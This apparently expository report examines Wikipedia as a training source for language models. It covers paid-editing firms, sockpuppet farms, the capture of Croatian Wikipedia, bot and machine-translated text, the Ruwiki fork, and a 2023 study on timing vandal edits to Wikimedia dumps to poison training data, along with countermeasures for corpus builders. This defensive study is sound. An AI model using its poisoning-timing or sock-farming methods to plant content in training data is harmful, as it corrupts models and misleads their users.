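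Clients also pay to make criticism less visible, and some firms have tried to delete it. In 2020, two administrators of French Wikipedia posed as customers and asked several agencies for price quotes. One agency told them that deleting well-sourced criticism wouldn't work because other editors would put it back. It offered instead to hide the criticism among new, positive material, as The Signpost's *2019 Picture of the Year, 200 French paid editing accounts blocked* (2020) reports.

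Some sellers offer protection from deletion, which can amount to extortion. According to Wikipedia's scam warning, a paid editor proposes an article for deletion, rejects someone's draft, or waits for a genuine reviewer to reject it. The editor then offers the author a new version for a one-time fee and "protection" for a monthly one. Some falsely claim to be administrators or Wikimedia Foundation employees. If other volunteers delete the new article too, the customer is unlikely to get a refund.

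Large clients may never deal with the person who makes the edits. Qatar hired Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, and Portland hired a middleman to edit Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors had already caught Portland making such edits itself. When a firm uses a contractor, Wikipedia's editors can find and block the accounts without learning who the firm or its client is.

The contractor also needs accounts that look like those of ordinary volunteers. Wikipedia's draft on sock farming, which editors have not adopted as policy, describes how people produce them. They create many accounts at once and leave some to age, because older accounts seem more genuine. They build up an editing history with harmless work such as spelling corrections, which software can do. They then sell the accounts to someone who treats them as disposable and uses them for paid editing. Sock farming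 is a cheap way to pass the threshold of 30 days and 500 edits for editing many disputed articles.

### Three operations compared

The table compares three operations that journalists or Wikipedia's volunteers exposed.

| | Wiki-PR | Orangemoody | Portland's contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 2013 | 2015 | 2026 |
| Known size | More than 250 blocked accounts and, by one report, several thousand articles | 381 blocked accounts and 210 deleted articles | Articles for at least three clients |
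| Duration | Up to three years before its ban | Start date unknown | About a decade |
| Method | Wrote and maintained articles for clients who approached it | Sought out people whose articles other editors had rejected | Made small changes to existing articles |
| How it came to light | A sockpuppet investigation and press reports | A two-month investigation by volunteers | Former employees talked to a reporter, who checked the edit histories |

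The figures for Wiki-PR are the least certain. Investigators attributed a large group of sockpuppets, known as Morning277, to the firm, but Palmer, reporting for the International Business Times, found that this was probably wrong. A paid editor named Wood said that dissatisfied clients sometimes hired a second editor, so competitors' accounts could edit the same article. Two accounts that promote the same company may therefore be run by unrelated editors.

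Editors named the Orangemoody group after the first account they uncovered. According to Price (2015), in *Wikipedia Blocks 381 User Accounts For Dishonest Editing*, most of the articles it created promoted businesses, business people or artists, and they contained biased information and possible copyright violations. The group had nearly two accounts for every article that editors deleted, so losing an account did it little harm. Andrew Lih, who wrote a history of Wikipedia, told Williams (2015), in *Wikipedia Editors Uncover Extortion Scam*, that the group contacted newcomers whose articles had been turned down, whereas Wiki-PR's clients came to it. Contacting newcomers was risky because anyone who refused to pay could become a witness against the group.

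Portland's contractor worked more quietly. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ), a British newsroom, learned about the work from six former Portland employees. TBIJ's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* describes edits for Qatar that qualified criticism or buried it under more favourable material. The edits also obscured mentions of a major terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. One former employee recalled, "The question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught." Other clients included a Libyan factional government and a failing billion-dollar philanthropic project. Mantzarlis notes Portland's statement that it has "a policy of strict adherence" to social media platforms' guidelines.

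In March 2026, Elon Musk endorsed a post that cited this investigation as proof that Wikipedia is corrupt. TBIJ called the post a complete distortion and said its reporting had shown how difficult secret paid editing is, quoting its reporter's conclusion that "it is hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia". That may be true of false claims, but the Qatar edits mostly changed how prominent true claims were, and the contractor kept working for about ten years.

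Nobody knows how typical these operations are, because a firm that is never caught doesn't appear in the record. Of these operations, the one that relied on small changes lasted longest. Alberto Fittarelli of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, told TBIJ that professionals prefer such changes because they are likely to stay up longer.

### Disclosure and enforcement

After the Wiki-PR case, the Wikimedia Foundation changed its terms of use, which since June 2014 have required anyone paid to edit to disclose their employer or affiliation. The Signpost warned at the time that the foundation would have to enforce the broadly worded rule selectively to avoid catching well-meaning editors. For example, a museum curator who corrects a date during working hours might count as a paid editor.

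As with sockpuppetry, administrators can enforce the rule without judging the text. But they have to find out who paid, and the article rarely shows this. In 2023, the foundation planned a consultation on its terms of use that could lead to stronger enforcement of the disclosure requirement, according to The Signpost's *News and notes* (2023).

Editors report suspected paid editing on the conflict-of-interest noticeboard, a public page where others can examine the evidence. Investigating a case can take a lot of work. In the French investigation of 2020, the two administrators asked each agency for examples of its past work, which gave them the names of clients. One administrator, Jules*, then spent dozens of hours searching the edit histories of those clients' articles for accounts that had worked on several of them. His search led to agencies that the pair had never contacted.

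They found more than 200 accounts, which had made around 19,000 edits. About 80 seemed to belong to public relations firms, and the other 120 probably belonged to companies' own press offices. The head of one firm objected that the firm had only trained companies to contribute and that the edits were therefore not paid. Training a client's staff doesn't remove the need for disclosure, since those employees would still be editing for their employer.

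After an editor reported the French findings on the English noticeboard, the administrator MER-C blocked 85 of the accounts on English Wikipedia, 41 of which had already edited there. MER-C described the response to paid editing across language editions as "very piecemeal" and wanted a noticeboard that covered all of them. Without one, an account blocked on one edition may keep editing another, and a multilingual training corpus includes text from both.

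Volunteers also review draft articles, which people who are new to Wikipedia or have a conflict of interest can submit for approval. This review stops many advertisements from becoming articles, but it wouldn't have stopped Portland's contractor, who changed existing articles. The rejected drafts also helped Orangemoody find people who badly wanted an article.

The foundation can also send in lawyers. In November 2013, its law firm ordered Wiki-PR to stop editing until it met the conditions of a ban that volunteers had already imposed. The ed17 and Tony1 (2013), in *Foundation to Wiki-PR*, list three conditions:

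- Wiki-PR had to name every sockpuppet it had used, along with any other people it had recruited to edit.
- It had to list every article it had been paid to edit.
- It had to promise to use only disclosed accounts and to follow Wikipedia's content policies as closely as it could.

The list of articles would have been especially useful to anyone cleaning up the text. But according to the letter, quoted by The Next Web (2013), Wiki-PR had admitted it was still marketing paid editing despite the ban.

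Legal threats don't seem to have ended the business. Wiki-PR's founders also ran Status Labs, which, according to former employees, kept editing clients' articles. The Signpost's *The ball is in your court* (2020) reports that editors voted 100 to 2 that year to ask the foundation to enforce its terms against Status Labs. Editors had banned the firm seven years earlier. Volunteers do most of the work of policing paid editing. According to the letter to Wiki-PR, quoted by MediaPost, they were "effectively forced to shoulder the costs" of commercial editing because they had to keep searching for false accounts.

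### Automatic detection

Researchers were trying to detect covert paid editing automatically by May 2020, when The Signpost covered the subject. Orangemoody's promotional articles would be fairly easy to detect because the text looked like advertising. Edits like those for Qatar are harder to detect because the evidence of payment is usually outside the text.

*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tests AI agents that browse websites. In one example, an account connected to a drug company changes a sourced description of an antitrust fine to "negotiated agreement". The new phrase is plausible, and the editor's affiliation is the clue that something is wrong. In another case, an automatic moderator flags an accurate, properly sourced edit about a cartel, and the agent has to recognise that it should leave the edit alone. These cases test whether an agent looks beyond the article,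 so they don't measure how well software finds paid editors on the live site.

A detector therefore needs information about accounts as well as text. The draft on sock farming mentions machine-learning projects that look for clusters of farmed accounts, which behave differently from typical editors. Software could also start with an agency's known clients and list the accounts that edited several of their articles, which would automate part of what Jules* did and save many hours of reading. Wood's description of clients who switch editors suggests that this method would sometimes group competitors together. It would also find nothing if a contractor used a new account for every client.

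### Selling influence over a model

A company that pays for a Wikipedia edit can check the article the same day, but someone who pays to influence a model has to wait until a developer copies the article, trains on it and releases the model. Even then, a favourable answer could come from a newspaper or the client's own website. The delay and the uncertainty about the source make the service hard to sell honestly, though a dishonest seller could take credit for any answer the client liked.

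Firms would also have to change their techniques, because burying criticism or moving it to a less-viewed page affects readers more than it affects training. To change what a model says about a widely discussed subject, a firm would need to add or delete facts in many articles, and each edit would give editors another chance to notice.

Ordinary paid editing might be enough to affect a model's output on an obscure subject, such as a medium-sized company. The person who paid for a flattering version of the company's article in 2015 may have wanted only to impress customers, but a model trained on that text years later could still repeat it. No experiment has measured this effect for a real paid article.

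Public relations writers now encourage companies to think about Wikipedia and AI together. Torossian (2026), in *Wikipedia Decides Your AI Brand*, calls Wikipedia a crucial source for AI citations and says most brands' articles are often thin or outdated. This is marketing from an industry that earns money by improving companies' images. It also concerns citations, which chatbots can find by searching the web, as they did in Stoner's test. An edit could affect such answers within days, but the effect could end soon after a volunteer reverts the edit.

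A firm that sold edits to influence training data could be exposed through its customers, price quotes or staff, which an unpaid campaign doesn't need. Each of these has helped to expose a paid operation. The firm's undisclosed edits would also break Wikipedia's disclosure rule, even if they were accurate. A corpus builder could use the resulting account blocks just as it could use blocks for sockpuppetry.

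## Small language editions: capture and mass-produced text

The reliability of a list of blocked accounts depends on the administrators who do the blocking. English Wikipedia has hundreds of administrators, so a small group would struggle to take control. Most of the other 300 or so language editions are far smaller. In some, a few people have been able to decide what stays in any article they care about. In others, bots and people who don't speak the language have added much of the text. If a language has few other websites, such text may make up most of a model's training data in that language.

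### Fewer people to check each article

*Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that Serbian Wikipedia had about 704,000 articles and ten active administrators, or about one for every 70,000 articles. English Wikipedia had 411 active administrators at the time, a record low, but still about one for every 17,000 articles.

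Ordinary editors do most of the checking, and small editions are short of them. A volunteer who led a project to remove climate change denial from several editions said Wikipedia's defences against disinformation work well but need a lot of editors. Few small editions have an anti-vandalism bot to make up for the shortage. Damage therefore probably lasts longer, which makes it easier to time an edit so that a dump includes it. Outsiders also complain less often, because a historian who would object to a false claim in English may not be able to read it in Bosnian.

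Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) spoke to the volunteer for *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, which compares four editions in closely related languages. Croatian speakers can read most of the Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, and speakers of those languages can read most of the Croatian one. Yet only Croatian Wikipedia suffered governance capture, in which a small group gains control of an edition's administrators and rules and uses them to protect its own content. The last column below divides the number of articles by the average number of monthly active editors since 2016.

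| Edition | Articles | Active editors | Articles per active editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 1,200 |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 2,000 |
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 2,100 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 11,400 |

A group took over Croatian Wikipedia but not the neighbouring editions, even though Croatian Wikipedia had more editors for its size than they did. A shortage of editors explains why damage lasts, but it doesn't explain why the group took over that edition.

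### How a few administrators took control

Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people in 2022, including five Croatian and four Serbian editors. By their account, the takeover began when a second generation of administrators replaced the founders of Croatian Wikipedia, who had become less active between 2005 and 2007.

On Wikipedia, a "bureaucrat" is an editor who can appoint administrators. For a time, one member of the new group was practically the only active bureaucrat on Croatian Wikipedia, so newcomers could rise only if they got on with the people already in charge. Another member organised allies in private chats on Discord and Telegram, and installed friendly administrators and two checkusers. One of the checkusers later fabricated technical data about accounts to support a claim of innocence.

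The group could then punish anyone who objected. One administrator cited a policy against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out the edition's far-right bias. Another editor's additions on LGBT subjects were repeatedly removed, supposedly because of problems with language or style. The group also used sockpuppets to rig administrator elections.

The capture of Croatian Wikipedia severely distorted its articles. Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustasha, the fascist movement that governed Croatia during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions all called it a concentration and extermination camp, but from 2017 to 2020 Croatian Wikipedia called it a "collection and labor camp". The Croatian article also gave Holocaust deniers' much lower estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians' figures.

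Capture also corrupts the signals that a corpus builder could use to filter text. When administrators revert accurate edits, a revert-risk model trained on that history learns to flag accurate edits as damage. A builder who removed text by blocked accounts would have removed some of the dissenters' work and kept the group's. Selecting passages that had survived for years would have had the same result, because nobody could safely change the group's text.

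Models did train on this text. Google's multilingual BERT, released in 2018, learned from about 100 of the largest Wikipedias, including the Croatian one.

### What protected the neighbouring editions

The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions were less attractive targets, according to Kharazian and colleagues. Bosnian has the fewest speakers. Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia serves speakers of all the national varieties, so a nationalist has no obvious audience there. One Serbian editor described it as "a place for outcasts", and some interviewees thought hardly anyone read it. But it reached about two million devices a month, twice as many as the Bosnian edition and half as many as the Croatian, so its lack of a national identity probably mattered more than its size.

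Serbian Wikipedia was as attractive a target as Croatian Wikipedia. One of its founders said that early on, anyone who kept editing for a month became an administrator, and after two months a bureaucrat. This brought in many people with different politics before any faction could shut others out, although a hostile group could have gained the same positions. Another editor estimated that liberals and right-wingers were about evenly split.

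Serbian Wikipedia also had written rules for removing administrators and for when administrators could block people. Voters in its administrator elections needed an account at least three months old and a minimum number of recent edits, which made it harder to rig a vote with sockpuppets. Croatian Wikipedia had no finished blocking policy, and its page on administrators still didn't explain how to remove one in June 2021, after the group had lost power.

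Several interviewees also credited Wikimedia Serbia, a local nonprofit that supports the edition. Such organisations rarely get involved in articles, but because they work with schools and the press, more outsiders would notice a takeover.

Kharazian and colleagues conclude that the risk is highest when an edition is a valuable target, has a closed leadership and runs on personal relationships instead of written rules. This explanation fits the two main cases, but they developed it after they knew how both had turned out. Much of their evidence about Serbian Wikipedia's openness also came from one of its founders. They mention reports of similar problems on the Azerbaijani, Chechen, Hindi and Japanese editions, and studying these would be a good test of the explanation. Japanese Wikipedia is one of the largest editions, so size does not fully protect an edition.

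### How the capture ended

Croatian newspapers were writing about the problem by 2013, and the education minister told students that year not to use the site. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* reports that several editors tried to regain control and failed.

The successful attempt came from outside the edition. In November 2020, after a discussion open to editors from every Wikimedia project, the community banned the group's leader, an administrator called Kubura, from all the projects. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) quotes a participant who said Kubura had an "army of socks". Other members of the group lost their administrator rights in March 2021. That June, the Wikimedia Foundation published a 61-page report in which an anonymous expert described the edition as captured.

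Critics had complained for years about how Croatian Wikipedia's articles presented history, but the Wikimedia Foundation stepped in because of evidence of sockpuppets, according to The Record. As a result, the group behind the articles lasted about seven years after the press exposed what it was writing. English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee also tends to act on conduct when the complaint is about content.

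Repairing the text took longer than replacing the leadership. In 2022, one of the new administrators told Kharazian and colleagues that fighting vandalism still took significant time, which left less for writing the rules the edition lacked. A corpus builder therefore can't assume that a copy from 2021 is sound just because Kubura had gone.

### The 2026 bans on Serbian Wikipedia

On 30 March 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six Serbian Wikipedia editors from all its projects. They included administrators and some of the edition's most active editors. Three other administrators then gave up their rights voluntarily.

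The Wikimedia Foundation rarely bans editors. It banned 93 people between 2012 and September 2021, about ten a year, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021). In December 2022, it banned 16 more in the Middle East and North Africa for what it called conflict-of-interest editing. Seven of them were administrators of Arabic Wikipedia.

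The foundation gave no public reasons for the Serbian bans. Bluerasberry and colleagues think that complaints about nationalist bias probably played a part. In 2024, the Serbian magazine *Vreme* accused the edition of playing down Serbian war crimes and named several of the people the foundation later banned. In 2025, another magazine, *Radar*, found that the edition's articles on anti-corruption protests used the government's framing.

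But an experienced Serbian editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six had no apparent connection to each other, so they may not have been a group. Some supported the government, some opposed it, and others had rarely edited political subjects. If the six were not a group, Serbian Wikipedia was not captured the way Croatian Wikipedia was. It would also mean that an edition with mixed politics, which supposedly protected Serbian Wikipedia, can still publish nationalist history, perhaps because editors who disagree about the government agree about the wars of the 1990s.

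Without an explanation of the bans, a corpus builder can't tell whether the foundation objected to what the editors wrote, how they treated other editors or something else, so the bans are little help in deciding which text to flag. In the Croatian case, the public report came about seven months after the ban.

The bans also weakened an edition that already had few administrators, and some Serbian editors protested in an open letter about losing so many without warning. Mass removals may be necessary when a group has taken over an edition, but otherwise they leave fewer people to watch the articles.

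### Text from bots and people who don't know the language

An edition can fill with poor text without anyone trying to control it. By 2023, bots had created 49% of Serbian Wikipedia's articles and made 53% of its edits. Bots often build short articles from databases, which is a quick way to cover every village in a country. The facts may well be right, but the articles contain little natural writing.

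Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is the extreme case. Its Wikipedia has more than six million articles, nearly as many as the English one, because a program called Lsjbot wrote most of them. Lsjbot's Swedish creator had it fill in sentence templates with data about species and places. Training data taken from the whole edition would repeat the same few sentences with different names in them.

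In 2020, a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written more than 20,000 of Scots Wikipedia's articles, largely in English with Scots-looking words and spellings. The teenager seems to have meant well and had been editing for years. On a busier edition, somebody would probably have stepped in after the first few articles.

Machine translation lets anyone add text to a small Wikipedia edition in minutes, even without knowing the language. In 2025, Wikimedia's language committee agreed to close the Greenlandic edition at its own administrator's request. People who didn't know Greenlandic had filled it with faulty translations, and there were hardly any speakers to correct them. English Wikipedia now restricts machine-written text, but such a rule wouldn't help an edition with nobody to enforce it.

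Machine-translated articles can also make later translations worse. A developer trains a model on an edition full of mistakes, someone uses the model to translate more articles, and those articles end up in the next dump. If fluent speakers wrote 300 of an edition's 1,000 articles and other people add 500 machine translations, the fluent share falls from 30% to 20%. The damage to real models is hard to measure because the dumps don't mark which sentences came from a machine.

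The usual cleaning steps catch only some of this text. A two-sentence article about a beetle would pass Škorić and Palma's 80-character minimum. Removing near-duplicates should work better on bot articles, which often differ only in names and numbers, but it would not remove the Scots articles, since each one was different.

Bad articles can also affect how a builder filters the rest of the web, since some filters, such as FineWeb-2's, rely on word lists from Wikipedia. If most of an edition is bad machine translation, the filter may favour web pages with the same mistakes. The safest check is to have a fluent speaker read a random sample before training, which would have exposed the problem with Scots within an hour.

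### Ruwiki, an edited copy of Russian Wikipedia

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy an edition and change it elsewhere without persuading its editors. Ruwiki, launched in June 2023, is a copy of Russian Wikipedia that its staff or volunteers edit to comply with Russian law. Its founder, Vladimir Medeyko, previously ran Wikimedia Russia, the local organisation that supported Wikipedia.

In *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025) identified what Ruwiki had changed in its first months. Ruwiki had copied Russian Wikipedia's revision numbers along with its text, so the researchers could check whether Ruwiki's latest revision of each of 1.9 million articles also existed in Russian Wikipedia's history. If it did, Ruwiki had not edited the article. Otherwise, they compared Ruwiki's text sentence by sentence with the last revision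 the two sites shared.

Ruwiki left 97.33% of the articles unchanged, and another 0.92% were missing or inaccessible. Its editors changed the remaining 1.75%, or 33,664 articles, but altered the text in only about 18,500 of them. Someone who compared 100 random articles would have had almost a 40% chance of finding no altered text.

Ruwiki changed few articles overall, but these included 77.5% of the articles that concerned both Russia and Ukraine, and they received 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views. Trokhymovych and colleagues sorted the changes into types by having a language model summarise about 30,600 of them and then grouping similar summaries.

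| Type of change | Share of articles sorted |
|---|---|
| Moving territory from Ukraine to Russia | 24.2% |
| Updating templates and other page data | 18.2% |
| Adding labels such as age ratings | 11.8% |
| Changing words used for the war | 11.2% |
| Removing a notice that urges editors to take care | 10.4% |
| Altering or removing details of sanctions | 8.2% |
| Adding Russian legal templates to pages on medicines | 5.3% |
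| Changing text on LGBT rights and history | 0.5% |
| Other | 10.2% |

The changes to territory, war terms and sanctions add up to 44%, or about 13,400 articles. Typical edits replaced "Donetsk Oblast" with "Donetsk People's Republic" or removed the words "invasion" and "war". Ruwiki's editors also deleted many links to Ukrainian government websites and added links to Russian ones.

The percentages in the table are rough, because the same language model summarised the changes, named the groups and judged whether each change belonged in its group. The counts of changed articles don't depend on the model, but the study left out articles Ruwiki wrote from scratch. Its data also ends in September 2023, and the site has probably moved further from the original since then.

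Ruwiki's editors also made more of their edits during weekday working hours, 53% compared with 40% on Russian Wikipedia. This could mean that Ruwiki pays its editors, or just that Russian Wikipedia's editors are spread over more time zones.

Medeyko has announced plans to train language models on Ruwiki. This could affect their output. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite earlier research in which systems linked political concepts with different adjectives depending on whether they were trained on Wikipedia or on an online encyclopedia subject to national regulation.

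### Whether a crawler would notice

A builder who uses Wikimedia's dumps won't get Ruwiki's text by accident. One who uses a web crawl might, but the crawler records each page's address, so the whole site is easy to exclude. If nobody excludes it, the text would be hard to notice, because the pages have the same layout and encyclopedic style as the originals and a quality filter would probably rate them about the same.

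Removing duplicates could make the problem worse. Ai2 kept only the latest version of near-identical pages in Olmo 3's web text. If a builder did the same with Russian pages and the crawler had visited Ruwiki last, Ruwiki's version of an article would replace Wikipedia's where Ruwiki had changed only the name of a region. If Ruwiki had rewritten more of the article, both versions might survive, and the model would train on conflicting accounts.

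Excluding Ruwiki wouldn't remove copies of its articles on other websites. To find these copies, a builder could search for the altered sentences, since Trokhymovych and colleagues have published their data. The search would miss anything Ruwiki has changed since 2023.

Such copies may become more common. In November 2026, Russia's Prosecutor General's Office warned that it could declare the Wikimedia Foundation an "undesirable organisation", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia warns it could ban Wikimedia as ‘undesirable organisation’* (2026). If it did, the authorities would block the foundation's websites, and Russians who dealt with the foundation could be in legal danger, even abroad. Russian websites that now quote or copy Wikipedia would have a strong reason to use Ruwiki instead.

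A captured edition is harder to screen out than a copy like Ruwiki, because its text comes from Wikipedia's own address and appears in Wikimedia's dumps. There is also no untouched original in the same language to compare it with. A dataset builder could have compared the Croatian article on Jasenovac with the English or German one, and the first sentence would have been enough to raise suspicion.

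## Choosing which revision of an article to copy

Most corpus builders take whichever revision of an article was live when Wikimedia's export reached the page. That revision may be a minute old and unread by anyone but its author. Wikipedia keeps earlier revisions, so a builder could choose one that other people have had time to check. Several rules for choosing a revision would keep out most vandalism, including vandalism timed to the export, with little downside. None would reliably keep out an accurate but one-sided paragraph that other editors leave alone.

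### Timing an edit to the dump

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) measured how quickly editors revert changes and estimated how often an attacker could get a bad edit onto a page just before the export copies it.

At the time, Wikimedia made a dump of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of ID number, and together they took nearly a day. An attacker had to predict when a program would reach a particular article. This was easy because the programs ran at almost the same speed each time, and Wikimedia published the start times live. If one dump reached an article nine hours after it started, the next would probably take about nine hours too.

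Dumps don't record when the export copied each page, so the researchers inferred it from public edit timestamps. The copy must fall between the last edit the dump includes and the first it omits. On a rarely edited page, these could be days apart, but edits to neighbouring pages in the export queue narrow the gap. The researchers could predict most copying times this way to within about 30 minutes.

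An attempt can fail in two ways. If the attacker edits too late, the export has already passed the page. If the attacker edits too early, someone may revert the edit before the export arrives. The study's success rate is the average, over all articles, of two numbers multiplied together:

**success = (1 if the edit came before the copy, otherwise 0) × (chance that nobody had reverted it by then)**

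In the study's data, 32% of reverts took more than an hour, so a well-timed edit had a fair chance of being copied. But whenever the researchers were uncertain, they assumed the worst case for the attacker. For example, if they knew only that an article was copied between 14:05 and 14:50, they would count an edit at 14:10 as too late, because the article might have been copied at 14:05. An edit at 14:00 would have to last until 14:50, which about a third of bad edits would do. They then shifted all the edits earlier or later by the same amount to find the best timing, which gave a success rate of 6.5% on English Wikipedia.

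The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to target than English. The median rate was 8.2%, and the range was 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so the timing is more predictable. The lowest rates may partly reflect the method, because copying times are harder to estimate where people rarely edit, and the researchers assumed this uncertainty would reduce the attacker's success.

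These are estimates, since the researchers made no edits to Wikipedia. To alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia, an attacker would have to make a bad edit to every one of its more than six million articles, and most of those edits would fail. The researchers acknowledge that administrators and automatic limits would stop the attacker long before they finished.

Targeting a single page is more realistic. If each attempt had a 6.5% chance of success, someone who tried before each of 12 monthly dumps would have a 55% chance of getting an edit into at least one. The edit would reach the training data only if the dataset's builder chose that dump.

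### What has changed since 2023

Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the study came out. Wikimedia has since rebuilt its export system, apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* lists the project's aims as guaranteeing a level of service and switching off the old system.

The new export draws on a daily updated table of every page's current revision, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. It also comes with checksums, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* describes. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. It lets a builder confirm that nobody altered the file after Wikimedia made it, but not that the pages in it were free of vandalism. The project pages mention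 neither a random copying order nor a holding period.

The switch to monthly dumps gives an attacker fewer chances each year. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* now directs people to the new files, but a developer on Wikimedia Phabricator says the "pages-articles" file that many builders use still comes from the old system, so the 2023 prediction method may still work on it.

For the new files, an attacker would need to know when the daily update reads each page. If it reads them all at about the same time, that time would be easier to predict, but editing many pages at once would be harder.

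A builder can also avoid the public schedule by using Wikimedia Enterprise, which lets customers request a fresh bulk copy when they choose. An attacker can't time an edit to a date that only the builder knows. A free account allows one such copy a month.

### Random order and holding periods

The 2023 study recommended two defences to Wikimedia. One was to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would know the day an article would be copied but not the hour. The study estimated that vandalism takes 2.5 hours to catch on average. A single bad edit would therefore be live for an average of 2.5 of the 24 hours, and the export would have a 1 − 2.5/24 chance of missing it, or just under 90%.

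That leaves about a 10% chance of success. The study estimated 6.5% without the defence, but that figure is deliberately low, while the 10% comes from an ordinary average. A fairer comparison is with the 32% of bad edits that would last if the attacker made them an hour early. On that basis, random order would cut the attacker's chances by about two thirds.

Some bad edits last much longer than average. Half of the reverts came within five minutes, but about 10% took more than a day. An edit that stays up all day gets into the dump whatever order the articles are copied in, and an attacker with several accounts could keep restoring the damage. Random order also doesn't keep out ordinary vandalism, which isn't timed to the dump.

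A builder with the full revision history can do something similar without waiting for Wikimedia. For each article, the builder picks a random moment in the past 30 days and takes the revision that was live then. An edit that lasted 2.5 hours would have about a 1 in 288 chance of entering the corpus. The text would be about two weeks older on average.

The study's other defence was a holding period. Wikimedia would copy the articles, wait, and then apply any changes or reverts that trusted editors had made in the meantime. If it applied everyone's changes, a vandal could use the wait to delete good text. Lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, counting only edits that somebody eventually reverted.

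Builders who train on copies that are already months or years old can use a very long holding period without waiting any longer. Someone using a March 2023 copy in 2025 could check each copied revision against two years of later edits. If an editor had reverted the copied text, the builder could use the version that the editor restored. This would remove much of the damage that editors had caught since, without making the other articles any older. In an edition captured by a group, though, it would bring back the group's version.

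### Waiting until a revision has stood

Another rule is to copy the latest revision that stood unchanged for at least T hours. A builder can apply it to the full history using only the time of each save:

1. List the article's revisions up to the copying time, newest first.
2. Calculate how long each one stood before the next save. For the newest, count up to the copying time.
3. Copy the first revision on the list that stood for at least T hours.
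4. If none did, copy the one that stood longest and flag the article for a person to check.

Here is an invented history of an article about a supermarket chain. The builder copies the article at noon on 1 June, with T set to 24 hours.

| Revision | Saved | What the editor did | How long it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 May, 09:00 | Wrote that the chain has 40 stores | 19 days |
| 2 | 20 May, 09:00 | Added an accurate, sourced but one-sided paragraph about a broken promise on eggs | 10 days 23 hours |
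| 3 | 31 May, 08:00 | Corrected the number of stores to 35 | 12 hours |
| 4 | 31 May, 20:00 | Replaced the opening sentence with an insult | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 31 May, 20:30 | Restored the text of revision 3 | 15 hours |
| 6 | 1 June, 11:30 | Replaced the opening sentence with a false claim of bankruptcy | 30 minutes so far |

Revisions 6, 5, 4 and 3 fail, so the builder copies revision 2. This keeps out both pieces of vandalism but loses the correct number of stores, which nobody had disputed. The correction had been up for only 12 hours before the vandal interrupted it, and for another 15 after a patroller restored it.

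The builder can fix this by adding together the time that revisions with identical text were live. Revisions 3 and 5 have the same text, which was live for 27 hours in total. That is enough, so the builder copies revision 5. But a vandal who kept restoring the same insult would also build up time, so a person still needs to check articles in the middle of an edit war.

The simple version of the rule also gives attackers a new way to interfere. Someone who dislikes a correction could leave it in place and change a comma elsewhere in the article every 20 hours. No new revision would stand for 24 hours, so the builder would keep copying the text from before the correction. Ordinary editing can have the same effect on a very busy page. During a war or an election, an article may change every few minutes for weeks, and the last revision to stand for 24 hours may predate the events people most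 want to know about.

### Reviewed revisions

How long a revision has stood is only indirect evidence that someone has looked at the text. Some editions, including German Wikipedia, record the check itself using a system called FlaggedRevs. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) studied this system in 17 languages. FlaggedRevs usually holds back edits by newcomers and people without accounts until a trusted editor has checked them for vandalism and obvious mistakes. The reviewer can approve, revert or improve the edit. Until an edit is reviewed, readers see the last reviewed revision by default.

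On German Wikipedia, a builder would lose very little by copying only reviewed revisions. German Wikipedia's *Page review statistics* (2024) show that all but 119 of its 2,922,105 articles had a reviewed revision that June. Newer edits were waiting for review on 7,579 articles, so the rule would change the text of about one article in 386. Half of the edits by people who weren't logged in waited less than 30 minutes, although one in 20 waited more than three and a half days.

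Other editions are slower. Tran and colleagues report a median wait of more than 13 days on Russian Wikipedia, which had 2,422 reviewers, compared with about 20,000 on German Wikipedia. That is a long time for a newcomer waiting to see an edit appear, but it hardly matters for a training corpus, since the rest of the text may be years old.

The source determines whether a builder gets reviewed text by default. A web crawler normally visits without logging in, so it should see the reviewed version of a German article. A dump of current revisions would include the newest text even if nobody had reviewed it yet. To choose reviewed revisions from the dumps, a builder would have to combine the revision history with a separate file that lists reviews, as Tran and colleagues did.

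Wikimedia Phabricator's *Rewriting PendingChangesBot from PHP to Python* describes a second way of running the system, in which everyone sees new edits immediately and reviewers check them afterwards. Review gives a crawler no protection on editions that work this way.

#### Effects on contributors

Wikipedia editors have long worried that holding back edits drives newcomers away. Tran and colleagues compared the 12 months before and after each of the 17 editions adopted the system. Readers saw far fewer bad edits after adoption. The monthly number of visible edits that editors later reverted fell by 1.78 standard deviations for people without accounts and 1.27 for all editors. Part of this drop is automatic, because a held edit that a reviewer rejects never becomes visible.

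The side effects looked small. People without accounts may have edited less. The study also tracked almost two million newcomers. The clearest effect on whether they came back was a drop of about 2% from a return rate of 67%, among registered newcomers whose first edit never became public. The system didn't measurably improve the quality of submissions. Results varied a lot between editions, so the study could have missed moderate effects, but it gives little support to the fear that review drives away large numbers of contributors.

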